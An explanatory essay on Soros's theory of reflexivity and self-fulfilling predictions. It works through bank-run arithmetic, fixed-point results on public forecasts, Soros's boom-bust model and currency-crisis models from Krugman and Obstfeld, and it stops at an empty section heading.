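# Soros's reflexivity and whether a powerful actor can make its own predictions come true

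## How a prediction can change what it predicts

Reflexivity is the two-way influence between what people believe about a situation and the situation itself. Economists and pollsters, unlike astronomers, have to account for it, because firms that read a recession forecast may cut their spending, and voters read polls. The investor George Soros made the word famous by building a theory of financial markets on it, though sociologists and economists had worried about the same effect for decades before him. People usually cite reflexivity to explain why social events are hard to predict, but it may also be useful, since someone whom many people believe, or whose own trades are large enough to affect the outcome, might be able to make their own forecasts come true.

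The standard illustration is a fictional bank run described by the sociologist Robert Merton in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In 1932, the Last National Bank is flourishing and its assets are sound, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. A queue at the tellers' windows alarms other depositors, who join it. The bank fails within the week. No bank keeps all its deposits in cash, so the rumour comes true once enough depositors believe it and withdraw their money. Merton contrasted this with Halley's comet, whose orbit stays the same whatever anyone predicts about its return.

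Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" only for a belief that is false at the start and sets off the behaviour that makes it true. He worried that the prophet would then point to the outcome, such as a ruined bank, as proof of having been right all along, which he called a "reign of error". Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, tightened the definition with two conditions. A different belief must have led to a different outcome, and at least some of the people involved must misread what happened. In a bank run, for example, the depositors think they spotted a failing bank, when their withdrawals made a sound one fail. The second condition rules out conventions such as driving on the left in Britain, where every driver knows that the only reason to do it is that everyone else does.

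Under a looser definition, which is more useful for studying powerful actors, a prediction is self-fulfilling if it comes true at least partly because someone made it or believed it. It need not have started out false, and the person who made it may fully understand how it helps bring about the outcome. Biggs also allows for such people, because he includes cases in which an instigator deliberately misleads others, as long as the others are deceived.

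Predictions can also defeat themselves. Merton mentioned these "suicidal" prophecies in a footnote and set them aside. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of how machine-learning models alter the data they predict, gives everyday examples of both self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions. When a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a clip, it displays the clip prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. When a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and the traffic thickens, so the prediction fails at least partly because people believed it.

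Whether a forecast helps make itself true or false depends a good deal on how people respond to one another. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers" and people who do the opposite "hermits". Depositors who join a bank run are trackers, while drivers who avoid a road because they expect others to take it are hermits.

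### One hundred depositors

Suppose a bank has 100 depositors who have each put in 1. It holds 40 in cash and has lent out the other 60. The borrowers will repay in full if the bank waits, but if it has to sell the loans early, it gets only half their value.

Suppose 30 depositors withdraw. The bank pays them from its cash, which leaves 10 in cash and 60 in loans to cover the 70 it still owes. Nobody loses anything as long as no more than 40 withdraw. With 50 withdrawals, the cash runs out and the bank has to raise another 10 by selling loans worth 20. That leaves 40 in loans for the 50 people who stayed, or 0.80 each. With 60 withdrawals, those who stayed get 0.50 each. With 70, they get nothing, because the bank can raise only 70 in total, 40 from cash and 30 from selling every loan. If all 100 come, only the first 70 in the queue get their money.

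If a depositor expects few withdrawals, she can safely stay at home and save herself a trip. If she expects a crowd, she may lose her whole deposit by staying, while going takes only an hour. Biggs uses this imbalance to explain why people act on rumours they cannot check: a needless withdrawal wastes a little time, but if the rumour is true, waiting for better information makes them more likely to lose their money. A bank can therefore fail even if all its depositors stay calm.

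The forecast that few depositors will withdraw their money from a bank comes true if everyone believes it, and so does the forecast that all of them will. Economists call this a case of multiple equilibria, meaning that several outcomes would each confirm the beliefs that lead to them. The bank's fundamentals, the conditions other than beliefs that affect the outcome, are the same in both cases.

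They still matter, because they determine whether two outcomes are possible. If the bank could sell its loans quickly at full price, it could pay all 100 depositors, and no one would have a reason to run. Deposit insurance has a similar effect, because if the state covers any loss, staying is safe whatever the other depositors do. Merton credited insurance and the other American banking laws of the 1930s with cutting the number of banks that suspended operations from an average of 2,276 a year around the 1929 crash to 28 a year in the twelve years after the reform. Biggs, however, found little evidence that runs had often brought down solvent banks.

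### When a published forecast can come true

Let ŷ stand for the forecast that someone publishes and y for the outcome that follows. The response function R is the rule that gives the outcome produced by each possible published forecast:

y = R(ŷ)

A fixed point is a forecast that equals the outcome it produces, so that ŷ = R(ŷ). Suppose that 10 of the bank's 100 depositors need their money this week whatever happens, and that the other 90 believe the newspaper's forecast. If the newspaper forecasts 40 withdrawals or fewer, only the 10 withdraw. If it forecasts more than 40, all 100 do. Forecasts of 30 and 60 would therefore both be wrong. The fixed points are 10 and 100.

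For a long time it was unclear whether forecasters could count on such a number existing. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that they could not, because any economic forecast published with authority and reach would change what people did and so invalidate itself. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered him in a 1954 paper on prices, as did Herbert Simon in a paper the same year on how polls affect elections. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which change nothing because the forecaster keeps them quiet, and asked when a public prediction can alter events and still come true. They and Simon concluded that this is possible whenever the outcome must lie within fixed bounds and R is continuous, which means that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

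With one quantity to forecast, the proof needs only a pencil, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give it in that form. Draw a square. Mark the forecast along the bottom, from 0 to 1, and the outcome up the side on the same scale. The diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right contains every point where forecast and outcome agree. Now draw R as a line from the left edge to the right edge without lifting the pencil. It has to start on or above the diagonal, because the diagonal starts at 0 and no outcome is lower than that. It has to finish on or below the diagonal, because the diagonal ends at 1 and no outcome is higher. Somewhere on the way the pencil must touch the diagonal, and at that point the forecast comes true after publication. (For many quantities at once the argument needs a theorem from topology, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but the idea is the same.)

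This result refutes the strong form of Morgenstern's claim, that people's reactions necessarily falsify a public forecast. But the result is narrower than it may sound.

Continuity guarantees a fixed point but isn't required for one. The newspaper's R jumps at 40 and still has two fixed points. A jump in the other direction can leave none. For example, suppose 100 drivers can use a bridge that flows freely with fewer than 50 cars on it. If the traffic report forecasts fewer than 50, all 100 take the bridge, and if it forecasts 50 or more, they all stay away, so every possible report is wrong. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives a subtler example, an event whose probability is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast can match the probability, but choosing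 at random between 50% and a slightly higher figure can make the forecasts right on average. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that for a whole economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved.

The forecaster also has to find the fixed point, which requires knowing R. Palacio-Vera points out that this includes knowing how far the public will believe the forecast, since a half-believed forecast has a different response function from a fully believed one. Grunberg and Modigliani were open about how much they were assuming. In the passage from their conclusion that Rochberg (1967) quotes in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, they claim only that correct public prediction is possible if correct private prediction is possible.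 They did not show that correct private prediction is possible.

### Which fixed point, and who picks it

The theorem guarantees at least one fixed point but gives no way to choose among several. If depositors differ in how much risk they will bear, the bank's response function R can be continuous and still have more than one. Suppose that for any forecast up to 40 withdrawals, only the 10 people who need their money come. Above 40, each additional withdrawal in the forecast brings three more people, until all 100 come at a forecast of 70. This R has fixed points at 10, 55 and 100.

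The middle one is unstable. If the newspaper publishes 54, then 52 people come. If it could replay the week, publishing the previous turnout each time, 46 people would come, then 28, then 10. If it started from 56 instead, 58 would come, then 64, 82 and 100. The bank and the depositors are the same in both cases, but raising the first published number by two leads to a ruinous week instead of a quiet one.

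A forecaster has no such choice with a crowd of hermits. Their response function slopes down while the diagonal slopes up, so the two can meet at most once, and the most a forecaster can do is find the one number that works. With trackers, several numbers may work, and a forecaster whom everyone believes can pick one. Palacio-Vera's model gives a related result. When everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public prediction is possible even where a correct private one is not. The forecaster's obstacle is then credibility, whereas for Grunberg and Modigliani it was knowledge. This seems to give the forecaster power over the outcome, but the result depends heavily on everyone believing the forecaster fully.

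A forecast that makes itself come true may still produce a result nobody wants. Forecasts of 10 and of 100 are equally accurate, but depositors lose nothing under the first and 30 under the second. Someone whose only aim was to be right would have no reason to prefer either. Matching the outcome can also be a poor standard of accuracy. In Perdomo's example, the forecasts that are right on average are all near 50%, so they are about as informative as a coin toss. A forecaster who announced 0% or 100% would be off by only one percentage point, because the announcement would have made the outcome nearly certain.

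In 1967 Rochberg, a graduate student then consulting for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, asked whether a national leader could carry out a policy by making the right prediction, in the right way, at the right time. He imagined a president who announces in the middle of a serious recession that it will be over in six months, perhaps with no good reason to think so, hoping that the optimism will shorten it. He expected the effect to be limited because people pay little attention to predictions obviously made to influence them, and because a source that keeps getting things wrong loses its influence. He could not tell how large the remaining effect might be.

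There are four different answers to whether a powerful actor can make its own predictions come true. Soros emphasizes that reflexivity limits foresight. If beliefs and events keep reshaping each other, nobody, however rich or trusted, knows how events will respond to a prediction well enough to aim at a particular outcome. Some economists argue that a run or a currency attack succeeds where the bank or currency was already weak, so the actor who seems to have caused the fall at most triggered it. Others think size and visibility can give an actor this power. A trader with enough money, or a speaker who everyone knows has everyone else's attention, may be able to tip a crowd from one self-fulfilling expectation to another. The fourth answer is that a forecast can make itself true, but may not benefit whoever made it.

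## The view that reflexivity limits foresight

Morgenstern, an Austrian, argued against economic forecasting in the thesis that qualified him to teach at a university. Statistics had advanced quickly, and according to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, many of his contemporaries were eager to use the new methods to forecast the economy. The Harvard Economic Service, for instance, based its forecasts on three curves labelled A, B and C. Morgenstern thought economies were too complicated for such regular patterns. His main objection, which better curves would not have answered, was that people's reactions spoil a published forecast.

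The economist Ludwig von Mises gives an example in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*. People hear in May that the crash ending a boom won't come before December. Everyone then wants to sell before December, so the boom ends early. Naming an earlier month wouldn't help, since people would try to sell before that one too. The forecaster could be right only by predicting the crash for today, because the announcement would itself start the selling.

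Morgenstern illustrated this with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes is fleeing Professor Moriarty on the train to Dover and can ride to the end or get off at a station on the way. He should get off early if Moriarty expects him in Dover, but stay on if Moriarty expects him to get off early, and so on without end. No published forecast of where Holmes will get off can come true if both men read it and act on it.

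*Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) formalizes the problem for financial markets. Suppose a share trades at $100, and a forecast that everyone trusts puts it at $110 next month, with no extra risk to the buyer. Traders immediately buy until the price reaches about $110. The only predictable profit left is a reward for bearing risk. So the forecast of a 10% rise over the coming month fails, although the forecast of a $110 price comes true a few weeks early. A forecaster could profit only by owning the shares before publishing the forecast.

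Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that a correct public forecast can still exist if people's reactions to it are continuous. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some authors think societies don't work this way and conclude that the theorem rarely applies. Bank runs do look more like jumps than smooth responses, but a correct forecast can exist even when reactions jump, as the newspaper's forecast of 10 withdrawals showed.

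Even if a fixed point exists, it may be hard to find. In a 1935 article, Morgenstern attacked theories that give everyone perfect foresight. He argued that to foresee the distant effects of their choices, people would have to master economic theory, including the theory that assumes they have this foresight. He called the people in such theories "demigods who are exactly alike". *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025) revives this criticism and applies it to current macroeconomics.

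The philosopher of science Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". In the Greek myth, an oracle warns King Laius that his son will kill him. Laius abandons the baby, strangers raise him, and the grown Oedipus kills Laius in a fight without knowing that Laius is his father. Laius believed the forecast and had the power to act on it, and his precautions led to his death.

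Popper once thought that this effect separated the social sciences from the natural ones. He later decided that expectations help bring about what is expected in biology too, according to a passage from his autobiography quoted in *The self-fulfilling prophecy and the sciences of man* (2019). *Popper and the Oedipus effect* argues that he never reconciled the effect with his belief that all the sciences share one method. Soros, who chose Popper as his tutor as a student at the London School of Economics, thought the two could not be reconciled and built his own theory on the difference between the social and natural sciences.

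### Understanding a situation while changing it

Soros published the theory in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987) and restated it in a 2013 essay, *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle*. He starts from two propositions. The first, fallibility, is that people who take part in a situation never understand it perfectly, especially when they go beyond single facts to an overall view. The second, reflexivity, is that these imperfect views affect the situation because people act on them. In *The Soros Lectures* (2010), he gives the example of a government that creates criminal behaviour by treating drug addicts as criminals.

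On this account, participants think both to understand the world, which Soros calls the cognitive function, and to change it to their advantage, which he calls the manipulative function. The sentence "It is raining" involves only the cognitive function, since nobody's opinion affects the weather. "This is a revolutionary moment" involves both, because whether it is true depends on what people do after hearing it.

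One can write the two functions as a pair of equations:

views = f(situation)

situation = g(views)

The views depend on the situation in the first line, and the situation depends on the views in the second, so neither can serve as a fixed input for calculating the other. This is what Soros means when he writes that each function deprives the other of its independent variable.

The circular dependence between views and events doesn't by itself make events unpredictable. Substituting the second line into the first gives views = f(g(views)), a fixed-point condition like the one for the newspaper's forecast. Such equations often have solutions, so someone who knew f and g could work out where beliefs and events might settle. Soros's conclusion therefore also requires fallibility. Nobody knows f and g, people's mistaken guesses about f and g are part of what the functions describe, and both functions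 change as people learn. Soros seems to accept this, since he writes that there would be no reflexivity without fallibility.

He calls the combination the human uncertainty principle. It relies on the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where one can put odds on the possible outcomes, and uncertainty, where one can't. Some human error is only risk, such as road accidents, which follow statistical patterns. Soros thinks that the misconceptions behind the euro crisis did not follow such patterns, and that probabilities are little help in understanding them. When people try to bring about a particular result, he expects some slippage between what they intend and what they do, and more between what they do and what happens.

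Beinhocker (2013) makes the idea more precise in *Reflexivity, complexity, and the nature of social science*. A thermostat reads a room's temperature and acts on it, but Beinhocker doesn't count it as reflexive because its rule never changes. People revise their rules, sometimes for the worse, so a forecaster has to predict those revisions too. These people are also trying to predict one another's mistakes.

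Feedback can make a system hard to predict even when it follows a fixed, known rule. Beinhocker imagines a thermostat that sets each new temperature from the last one, T, by the formula cT − cT². On a temperature scale from 0 to 1, with c at 4, a room that starts at 0.300 is at 0.45 after eight steps, while one that starts at 0.301 is at 0.72. A forecaster who knew the rule exactly but misread the thermometer by 0.001 would soon be badly wrong. With c at 2, however, both rooms settle at 0.5 and the misreading does no harm. Whether a feedback loop ruins foresight depends on how strong it is, and we can't learn from the formula how strong the loops in real markets are.

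### From boom to bust

In textbook theory, stock prices reflect a company's prospects. Soros thinks that they also change those prospects. Under negative feedback, market participants' views and reality correct each other and draw closer together, while under positive feedback they move further apart until the gap is too wide to ignore. He considers negative feedback more common, and sees the equilibrium of economic theory as an extreme case of it.

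In Soros's theory, a bubble needs a real trend and a misconception about that trend, each reinforcing the other. In a property boom, the trend is easy credit, and the misconception is that a building's value doesn't depend on how easily people can borrow. Cheap loans push prices up, rising prices mean fewer defaults, and lenders who see few defaults relax their standards and lend more.

Soros draws the typical course of a boom and bust as a curve with points from A to I. Between A and B, a company's earnings improve but investors haven't noticed yet. Between B and C they notice, and their expectations speed the trend up. From C to D, earnings or expectations may falter, which tests the trend, and the boom can end there. If it survives, investors are more convinced, so from D to E a setback in earnings no longer shakes them. From E to F, the gap between expectations and reality keeps growing.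 Soros calls point F the moment of truth, when people recognise that they have been wrong.

Before they collapse, prices go through a twilight period from F to G, in which people keep playing a game they no longer believe in. Soros quotes Chuck Prince, a former head of the bank Citigroup, who said late in the boom before the 2008 crisis, "We're still dancing." At G the trend turns down and prices lose their last support, and they crash from G to H. By H the pessimism has gone too far, and from H to I earnings steady and prices recover somewhat.

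Busts are faster than booms because of borrowing. Suppose an investor buys shares worth 100 with 20 of her own money and 80 borrowed, and her lender won't let the loan exceed 80% of the shares' value. If the shares rise to 110, she may borrow another 40 to buy more, leaving her with shares worth 150 and a loan of 120. If they fall to 90, the loan is too large, and she has to sell 40 to reduce it to 40 against shares worth 50. Both trades are the same size, but she chooses whether and when to buy, while the lender decides when she must sell. A 10% fall has forced her to sell nearly half her holding, and her selling pushes the price down for every other borrower. Soros sees no such asymmetry in currency markets, where he finds large waves lasting several years.

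The misconception differs from one boom to the next. In the 1970s, banks judged whether countries such as Brazil could repay by comparing debt with national income and debt payments with exports. They treated these ratios as objective facts, but their own lending improved the ratios, which encouraged more lending. In 1980 Paul Volcker, head of the American central bank, raised interest rates to fight inflation, and the bubble burst in 1982.

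An investor can learn little about dates from the model. A boom can pass through several climaxes, and Soros says that each may or may not turn out to be the real one. An investor who mistakes the test at C for the moment of truth at F will sell far too early. Soros claims only that one can identify trends without measuring them, and changes of trend without saying when they will happen. If he is right, anyone trying to end a boom by predicting its end faces a serious difficulty. A prediction that lowered prices without ending the trend could work like the test between C and D, and leave the investors who held on more confident than before.

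### Buying earnings with expensive shares

A company that issues shares while they are overpriced is Soros's clearest example of a price changing the facts it is supposed to reflect. The mechanism is simple, though his 2013 essay describes it in only one sentence.

A company earns $1m a year and has 1m shares, so it earns $1 per share. Investors expect fast growth and pay 20 times earnings, or $20 a share. A second company also earns $1m, but investors expect slower growth and pay only 10 times earnings, so it costs $10m. The first company issues 0.5m new shares at $20 each and uses them to buy the second. It now earns $2m on 1.5m shares, or $1.33 per share.

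Earnings per share have risen by a third, although neither business sells more than before. An investor who looks only at that figure sees the growth she was hoping for, and this growth seems to justify the high share price that made it possible. If she and others still pay 20 times earnings, the share price rises to $26.67 and the combined company is worth $40m, up from $30m for the two separate companies.

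To raise earnings per share by another third in the same way, the company must now buy a business that earns $2m, then one that earns $4m. The tenth purchase would have to earn $512m, so the company eventually runs out of businesses large enough to buy.

Investors may also lose faith earlier. Suppose that after the first purchase they decide to pay only 10 times earnings. The share price drops from $26.67 to $13.33, well below where it began. The company can no longer raise its earnings per share by buying other companies at 10 times earnings, because its own shares now sell at the same multiple. The growth stops, which makes the loss of faith look sensible.

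In *The Alchemy of Finance*, Soros applied his model to the American conglomerate boom of the late 1960s, when companies with highly priced shares used them to buy companies whose shares were cheaper. The arithmetic matches how the boom worked and shows why it could not last. It doesn't show that the managers foresaw the end, or that they bought companies only because of the price of the shares.

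### False theories that work for a while

Soros accepts that beliefs can influence events. In *The Alchemy of Finance* he remarked that the alchemists were wrong to try to change base metals by incantation, and could have succeeded in the financial markets instead. A car that breaks the laws of physics won't move, whatever its designer believes, but a false theory about society can change how people behave. The results may please the theory's supporters, he writes, "at least for a while, until objective reality reasserts itself". *The theory of reflexivity* (Ehnts and Carrión Álvarez, 2013) reports that he has elsewhere called such ideas "fertile fallacies", because they bring good results before anyone discovers their flaws.

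In one of Soros's examples, Barack Obama closely resembles the president Rochberg imagined in 1967. Soros claims that Obama made the recession after 2008 shorter and shallower by asserting that the economy was sound and promising a speedy recovery, and then suffered heavy political damage when the recovery disappointed people. Soros offers no evidence of what would have happened if Obama had said nothing. Obama also signed a large programme of spending and tax cuts in early 2009, so we can't infer from the recession's course how much effect his words had.

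Soros also thinks that his understanding of reflexivity helped him anticipate the 2008 crisis, even though he calls markets inherently unpredictable. He explains that he treats each investment as a guess to be tested. He compares his expectations with the market price and sees an opportunity where they differ. If the price then moves against him, he reconsiders, and either takes the loss or decides that the market is wrong and bets more. He says that this worked in markets where he could trade cheaply but failed in private companies, whose shares are hard to sell. The approach lets him act without much foresight because he can correct mistakes easily. It would be less useful to a government that has made a public promise, since withdrawing the promise would itself move the market.

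Soros therefore accepts that a powerful speaker can have a temporary effect. This fits a boom, where someone has to keep the belief going, much better than it fits a bank run. Biggs points out that bubbles and runs both end in financial failure, but the failure refutes what investors believed in a bubble and confirms what depositors feared in a run. If the depositors of the Last National Bank learned a month later that its assets had been sound, the bank would still be closed. A temporary effect is enough for an actor who needs a belief to last only until the outcome is irreversible.

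### Objections from economists and philosophers

Economists largely ignored Soros's theory of reflexivity before the 2008 crisis, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Soros and academics debate reflexivity and economics* (2014). In 2013, the *Journal of Economic Methodology* devoted a special issue to the theory, and its editors invited Soros to contribute a new article and 18 scholars to respond.

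Some critics thought the theory contained little new. Richard Bronk's *Reflexivity unpacked* broke it into parts, such as self-reinforcing feedback and uncertainty, that other writers had already analysed well. Outside the special issue, Ehnts and Carrión Álvarez argued that *The Alchemy of Finance* was neglected because mainstream economists disagreed with its assumptions and their opponents found its ideas familiar. Soros largely concedes this. He names Knight, Keynes, Merton and Popper as people who saw all or part of the idea before him, and says that critics who call it obvious are right up to a point. He thinks it deserves attention because economists have built their theories as if it were false.

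Bronk also thinks Soros neglects the stories and mental models that investors share, which help form bubbles when the future is uncertain. This criticism seems more damaging here, because if most investors interpret events through the same story, a speaker who can change that story might influence all of them at once. Soros describes separate, fallible minds and says little about how this would happen.

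Others objected to Soros's distinction between people and nature. Notturno (2013), in *Soros and Popper*, doubts that reflexivity is exclusive to social science or needs its own scientific method. Rosenberg (2013), in *Reflexivity, uncertainty and the unity of science*, starts with a predator and its prey, whose numbers and traits shape each other without either thinking about it. He then adds intentions step by step and finds that the process stays the same. Beinhocker would count a bacterium swimming towards sugar as reflexive, and says that hedge funds' automated trading programs have arguably created an artificial reflexive market. Soros partly conceded the point in a postscript, writing that a sharp division between the sciences could do more harm than good in the long run. These objections don't make forecasting any easier, however, and Rosenberg takes the biological cases as further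 support for Soros's theory in economics.

Testing the theory is a harder problem. In *Reflections on Soros*, Cross, Hutchinson and colleagues (2013) raise the Duhem–Quine problem. A prediction depends on several assumptions at once, so when it fails, nobody can tell which of them was wrong. If an investor bets that a boom is ending and prices rise, she may have misjudged the trend, the misconception or only the date. Soros himself points out that a scientist has to restore the starting conditions to repeat an experiment, and nobody can restore what the participants were thinking. He says that by Popper's strict standards, his own interpretation of markets is as pseudo-scientific as the orthodox one.

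Beinhocker defends Soros by separating forecasts from predictions. A forecast states what will happen at some future time, while a prediction, in the scientific sense, is anything that follows logically from a theory, including facts about the past. Darwin could not forecast how a species would evolve, but in 1859 he predicted that rocks older than the Cambrian contained fossils, and a century later scientists found them. In the same way, Beinhocker argues, Soros can't say when a bubble will burst, but his theory predicts that bubbles pass through specific phases, and the historical record seems to support this.

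The defence works only in part. (Beinhocker is also not disinterested, since he thanks the Soros-founded Institute for New Economic Thinking for its support.) Soros says that the test between C and D may or may not happen, and that negative feedback can stop a boom at any stage. A boom that ends at C therefore fits the model as well as one that ends in a crash. Darwin's prediction could have clearly failed, but it is hard to say what price history would count against Soros's model. Laboratory markets, such as those in *Reflexivity, expectations feedback and almost self-fulfilling equilibria* (2013), offer a stricter test of whether expectations reinforce themselves.

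The last objection is that economics already covers reflexivity. Guala (2013), in *Reflexivity and Equilibria*, argues that simple models can describe Soros's feedback loops using multiple equilibria or informational cascades, in which people copy earlier choices instead of relying on their own information. The bank with 100 depositors is a model of this kind, and it doesn't require anyone to be irrational. Beinhocker replies that the standard assumption of rational expectations includes two-way feedback between beliefs and the world, but leaves out the limits on what people can learn about a complicated world. Shaikh (2013), in *On the role of reflexivity in economic analysis*, also sharply contrasts rational expectations, which requires everyone's views to converge on one correct set of expectations, with Soros's theory, which expects them to stay wrong for long periods.

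Guala says that people in the market, and the theorists studying them, sometimes lack the information to tell where the equilibria and tipping points are, so he doesn't claim that the standard models give anyone foresight. He and Soros therefore disagree more about economics than about prediction, but their difference matters for a powerful actor. If the obstacle is missing information, a central bank that can see every bank's accounts, or a trader who knows how much others have borrowed, might locate a tipping point that the crowd can't. But if Soros is right that people keep changing their rules as they learn, the tipping point may have moved by the time the actor reaches it.

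## The view that weak fundamentals decide and speculators only trigger

Economists who study currency crises have tried to calculate where this kind of tipping point lies. If they can, a trader who makes a fortune from a falling currency may only have foreseen something that was going to happen anyway. Economists traditionally saw speculators this way, as "mere messengers bringing the bad news", according to Krugman (1996) in *Are Currency Crises Self-Fulfilling?* Finance ministers have usually blamed speculators for the crises.

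### Pegs and short sales

A currency peg is a government's commitment to hold its currency at or near a set exchange rate. Suppose a government promises that one crown will always buy one dollar. Its central bank keeps the promise by trading at that price with anyone who asks. When people sell crowns, the bank buys them with dollars from its reserves, so it needs to have dollars or be able to borrow them. It can also raise interest rates, which makes crowns more attractive to hold, or restrict people from moving money out of the country.

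A trader who expects the peg to break can sell borrowed crowns, a trade known as a short sale. She borrows 100 crowns and exchanges them for $100. If the crown falls to 80 cents, she buys back 100 crowns for $80, repays the loan and keeps $20, less her costs. If the peg holds, she changes her dollars back at the old rate and loses only her costs. Her costs are mainly the difference between the interest she pays on crowns and the interest she earns on dollars, plus trading fees. When that difference is small, she risks little for the chance of a large gain.

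A central bank can make this bet expensive. In May 1994, as Greece was about to remove its last controls on short-term movements of money, traders expected a devaluation and sold drachmas. Flood and Kramer (1996), in *Economic Models of Speculative Attacks and the Drachma Crisis of May 1994*, report that the Bank of Greece spent about $1 billion in a week, roughly a quarter of its liquid reserves. It then raised its overnight penalty rate to 185% a year, one-month deposit rates went as high as 50%, and the attack failed. At 50% a year, borrowing drachmas for a month costs about 4%, so a short seller loses money unless the currency falls by more than that.

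### A collapse with a date

Krugman's *A Model of Balance-of-Payments Crises* (1979) analyses currency pegs that are bound to fail. The government runs a budget deficit and covers it with credit from the central bank, which puts new crowns into circulation. People don't want to hold the extra crowns, so they exchange them for dollars, which drains the central bank's reserves. Krugman found that the peg ends before this gradual drain would have emptied the reserves, in a sudden attack that takes all that remain.

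Robert Flood and Peter Garber simplified the model in 1984, making it possible to calculate the date of the attack by hand. They used the shadow exchange rate, which is the price a dollar would have if the peg had already collapsed and the reserves were gone.

Suppose people want to hold 100 crowns at the peg. The central bank backs these crowns with $40 of reserves and 60 crowns of credit to the government. Credit grows by 2 crowns a month, so the reserves fall by $2 a month and would run out after 20 months. Once the peg ends, continued credit growth raises the price of a dollar by 0.02 crowns a month. People hold less of a currency that is losing value, so suppose they then want only 90 crowns at the old price.

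After an attack the reserves are gone, and the only crowns left are those the bank created as credit. The attack comes when these match the 90 crowns people still want. Credit starts at 60 and grows by 2 a month, so it reaches 90 after 15 months. The bank then has $10 left, and traders buy all of it. If R is the starting reserves, m the drop in the amount of money people want to hold and μ the monthly growth of credit, the date is

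t* = (R − m) / μ = (40 − 10) / 2 = 15 months

The shadow price of a dollar is 0.90 crowns in month 10, 1.00 in month 15 and 1.06 in month 18. Traders who attacked in month 10 would pay 1 crown for each dollar, which would be worth only 0.90 once the crown floated, so none would attack then. If they all planned to wait until month 18, each dollar would gain 6% when the peg broke, and each trader would try to buy before the others to take that profit. The planned date would therefore move earlier until it reached month 15, when there is no jump left to profit from.

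Everyone can therefore calculate when the collapse will come, so publishing a correct forecast adds nothing. If a famous speculator persuaded the whole market to attack in month 10, the crown would rise and her followers would lose a tenth of their money. The government has far more influence over the date. If it doubled credit growth to 4 crowns a month, the crown would later lose value twice as fast, the drop in money demand would double to 20, and the attack would come after only 5 months. Feenstra and Taylor write in their textbook that economists have successfully applied Krugman's model to many historical cases, including several Latin American crises of the 1980s.

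Krugman argued in 1996 that the central bank's peg would never reach month 17, when the bank would have $6 left. Everyone knows that the peg must end, so traders reason backwards from the end, and the crisis comes as soon as an attack can succeed. He was replying to the view that beliefs decide, which might seem right to someone who looked only at month 17. The peg would hold for the day if nobody attacked and break if everybody did, much like the bank with 100 depositors.

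All of this assumes that the central bank doesn't replace the crowns it takes out of circulation when it sells dollars during the attack. Real central banks usually do replace them, with new credit, which economists call sterilizing the attack. Flood, Garber and Kramer therefore concluded in *Collapsing Exchange Rate Regimes* (1995) that the standard model gives little guidance on then-recent attacks such as the one on the Mexican peso in December 1994. The concession is notable because Flood and Garber had built the linear version of the model themselves.

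### Governments that could hold on but may give up

In *The Logic of Currency Crises*, Obstfeld (1994) made the more basic objection that rich countries can borrow reserves, so they seldom abandon a peg because they have run out. They abandon it when they think defending it does more harm than good.

Sweden, for example, had pegged its krona to a basket of European currencies in 1991. When traders attacked the peg in September 1992, the country was in recession and its banks were in trouble. The central bank borrowed reserves and raised its overnight lending rate to 500% a year, and the peg survived. Traders attacked again in November, and this time the authorities let the krona float without a similar defense. Obstfeld thinks the government could not bear any more economic pain. It also had less need to prove its commitment to the peg, because Britain and Italy had by then left the Exchange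 Rate Mechanism (ERM), which held European currencies within agreed bands before the euro.

Investors don't seem to have predicted when the krona would fall, even if the date could have been worked out in advance. Obstfeld calculates that a German who rolled over one-month krona deposits from June 1991 to December 1992 lost 0.12% a year in marks, but would have earned 9.73% on mark deposits.

A government that weighs whether a peg is worth keeping is also influenced by what people expect. If investors expect a devaluation, they demand higher interest rates, and workers may demand higher wages, both of which make the peg more painful to keep. The same government might therefore keep the peg or devalue, depending on which everyone expects. Obstfeld argued in the 1980s, in *Rational and Self-Fulfilling Balance-of-Payments Crises*, that even a peg that could last forever may break down in this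 way.

This doesn't apply to every peg. Let θ be a peg's strength, the share of traders' combined money that would have to attack to break it. If θ is zero or less, the government will abandon the peg even if nobody attacks. If θ is above 1, the peg will survive even if every trader attacks. In between, it falls only if enough traders attack, so a peg with a θ of 0.5 has multiple equilibria. Obstfeld developed these three zones in work including *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features* (1995), and economists often call the middle zone "ripe for attack".

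Krugman replied to this argument in a 1996 paper. He accepted that governments weigh costs, but pointed out that their position often gets steadily worse, for instance because inflation is higher than abroad, which makes the currency increasingly overvalued. If everyone knows that the government must eventually abandon the peg, traders can reason backwards as before, and the peg falls as soon as it enters the middle zone.

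If the decline is only possible, the middle zone shrinks without disappearing. Suppose an attack can succeed once a currency is 10% overvalued, and the government would devalue unprompted at 30%. Let p be the probability that things will soon get worse. The most overvaluation a peg can survive is then roughly

p × 10% + (1 − p) × 30%

When p is 0.5, the peg must fall by the time overvaluation reaches 20%, so beliefs determine the outcome only when overvaluation is between 10% and 20%. When p is 0, beliefs determine the outcome over the whole range, and when p is 1, they never do.

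After the Asian crisis of 1997, Krugman changed his mind about self-fulfilling crises, writing in *Balance Sheets, the Transfer Problem, and Financial Crises* (1999), "I was wrong; Maury Obstfeld was right". Burnside, Eichenbaum and Rebelo took a middle position in *On the Fundamentals of Self-Fulfilling Speculative Attacks* (2000), arguing that fundamentals determine whether a crisis happens and beliefs determine when.

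### One threshold in the middle zone

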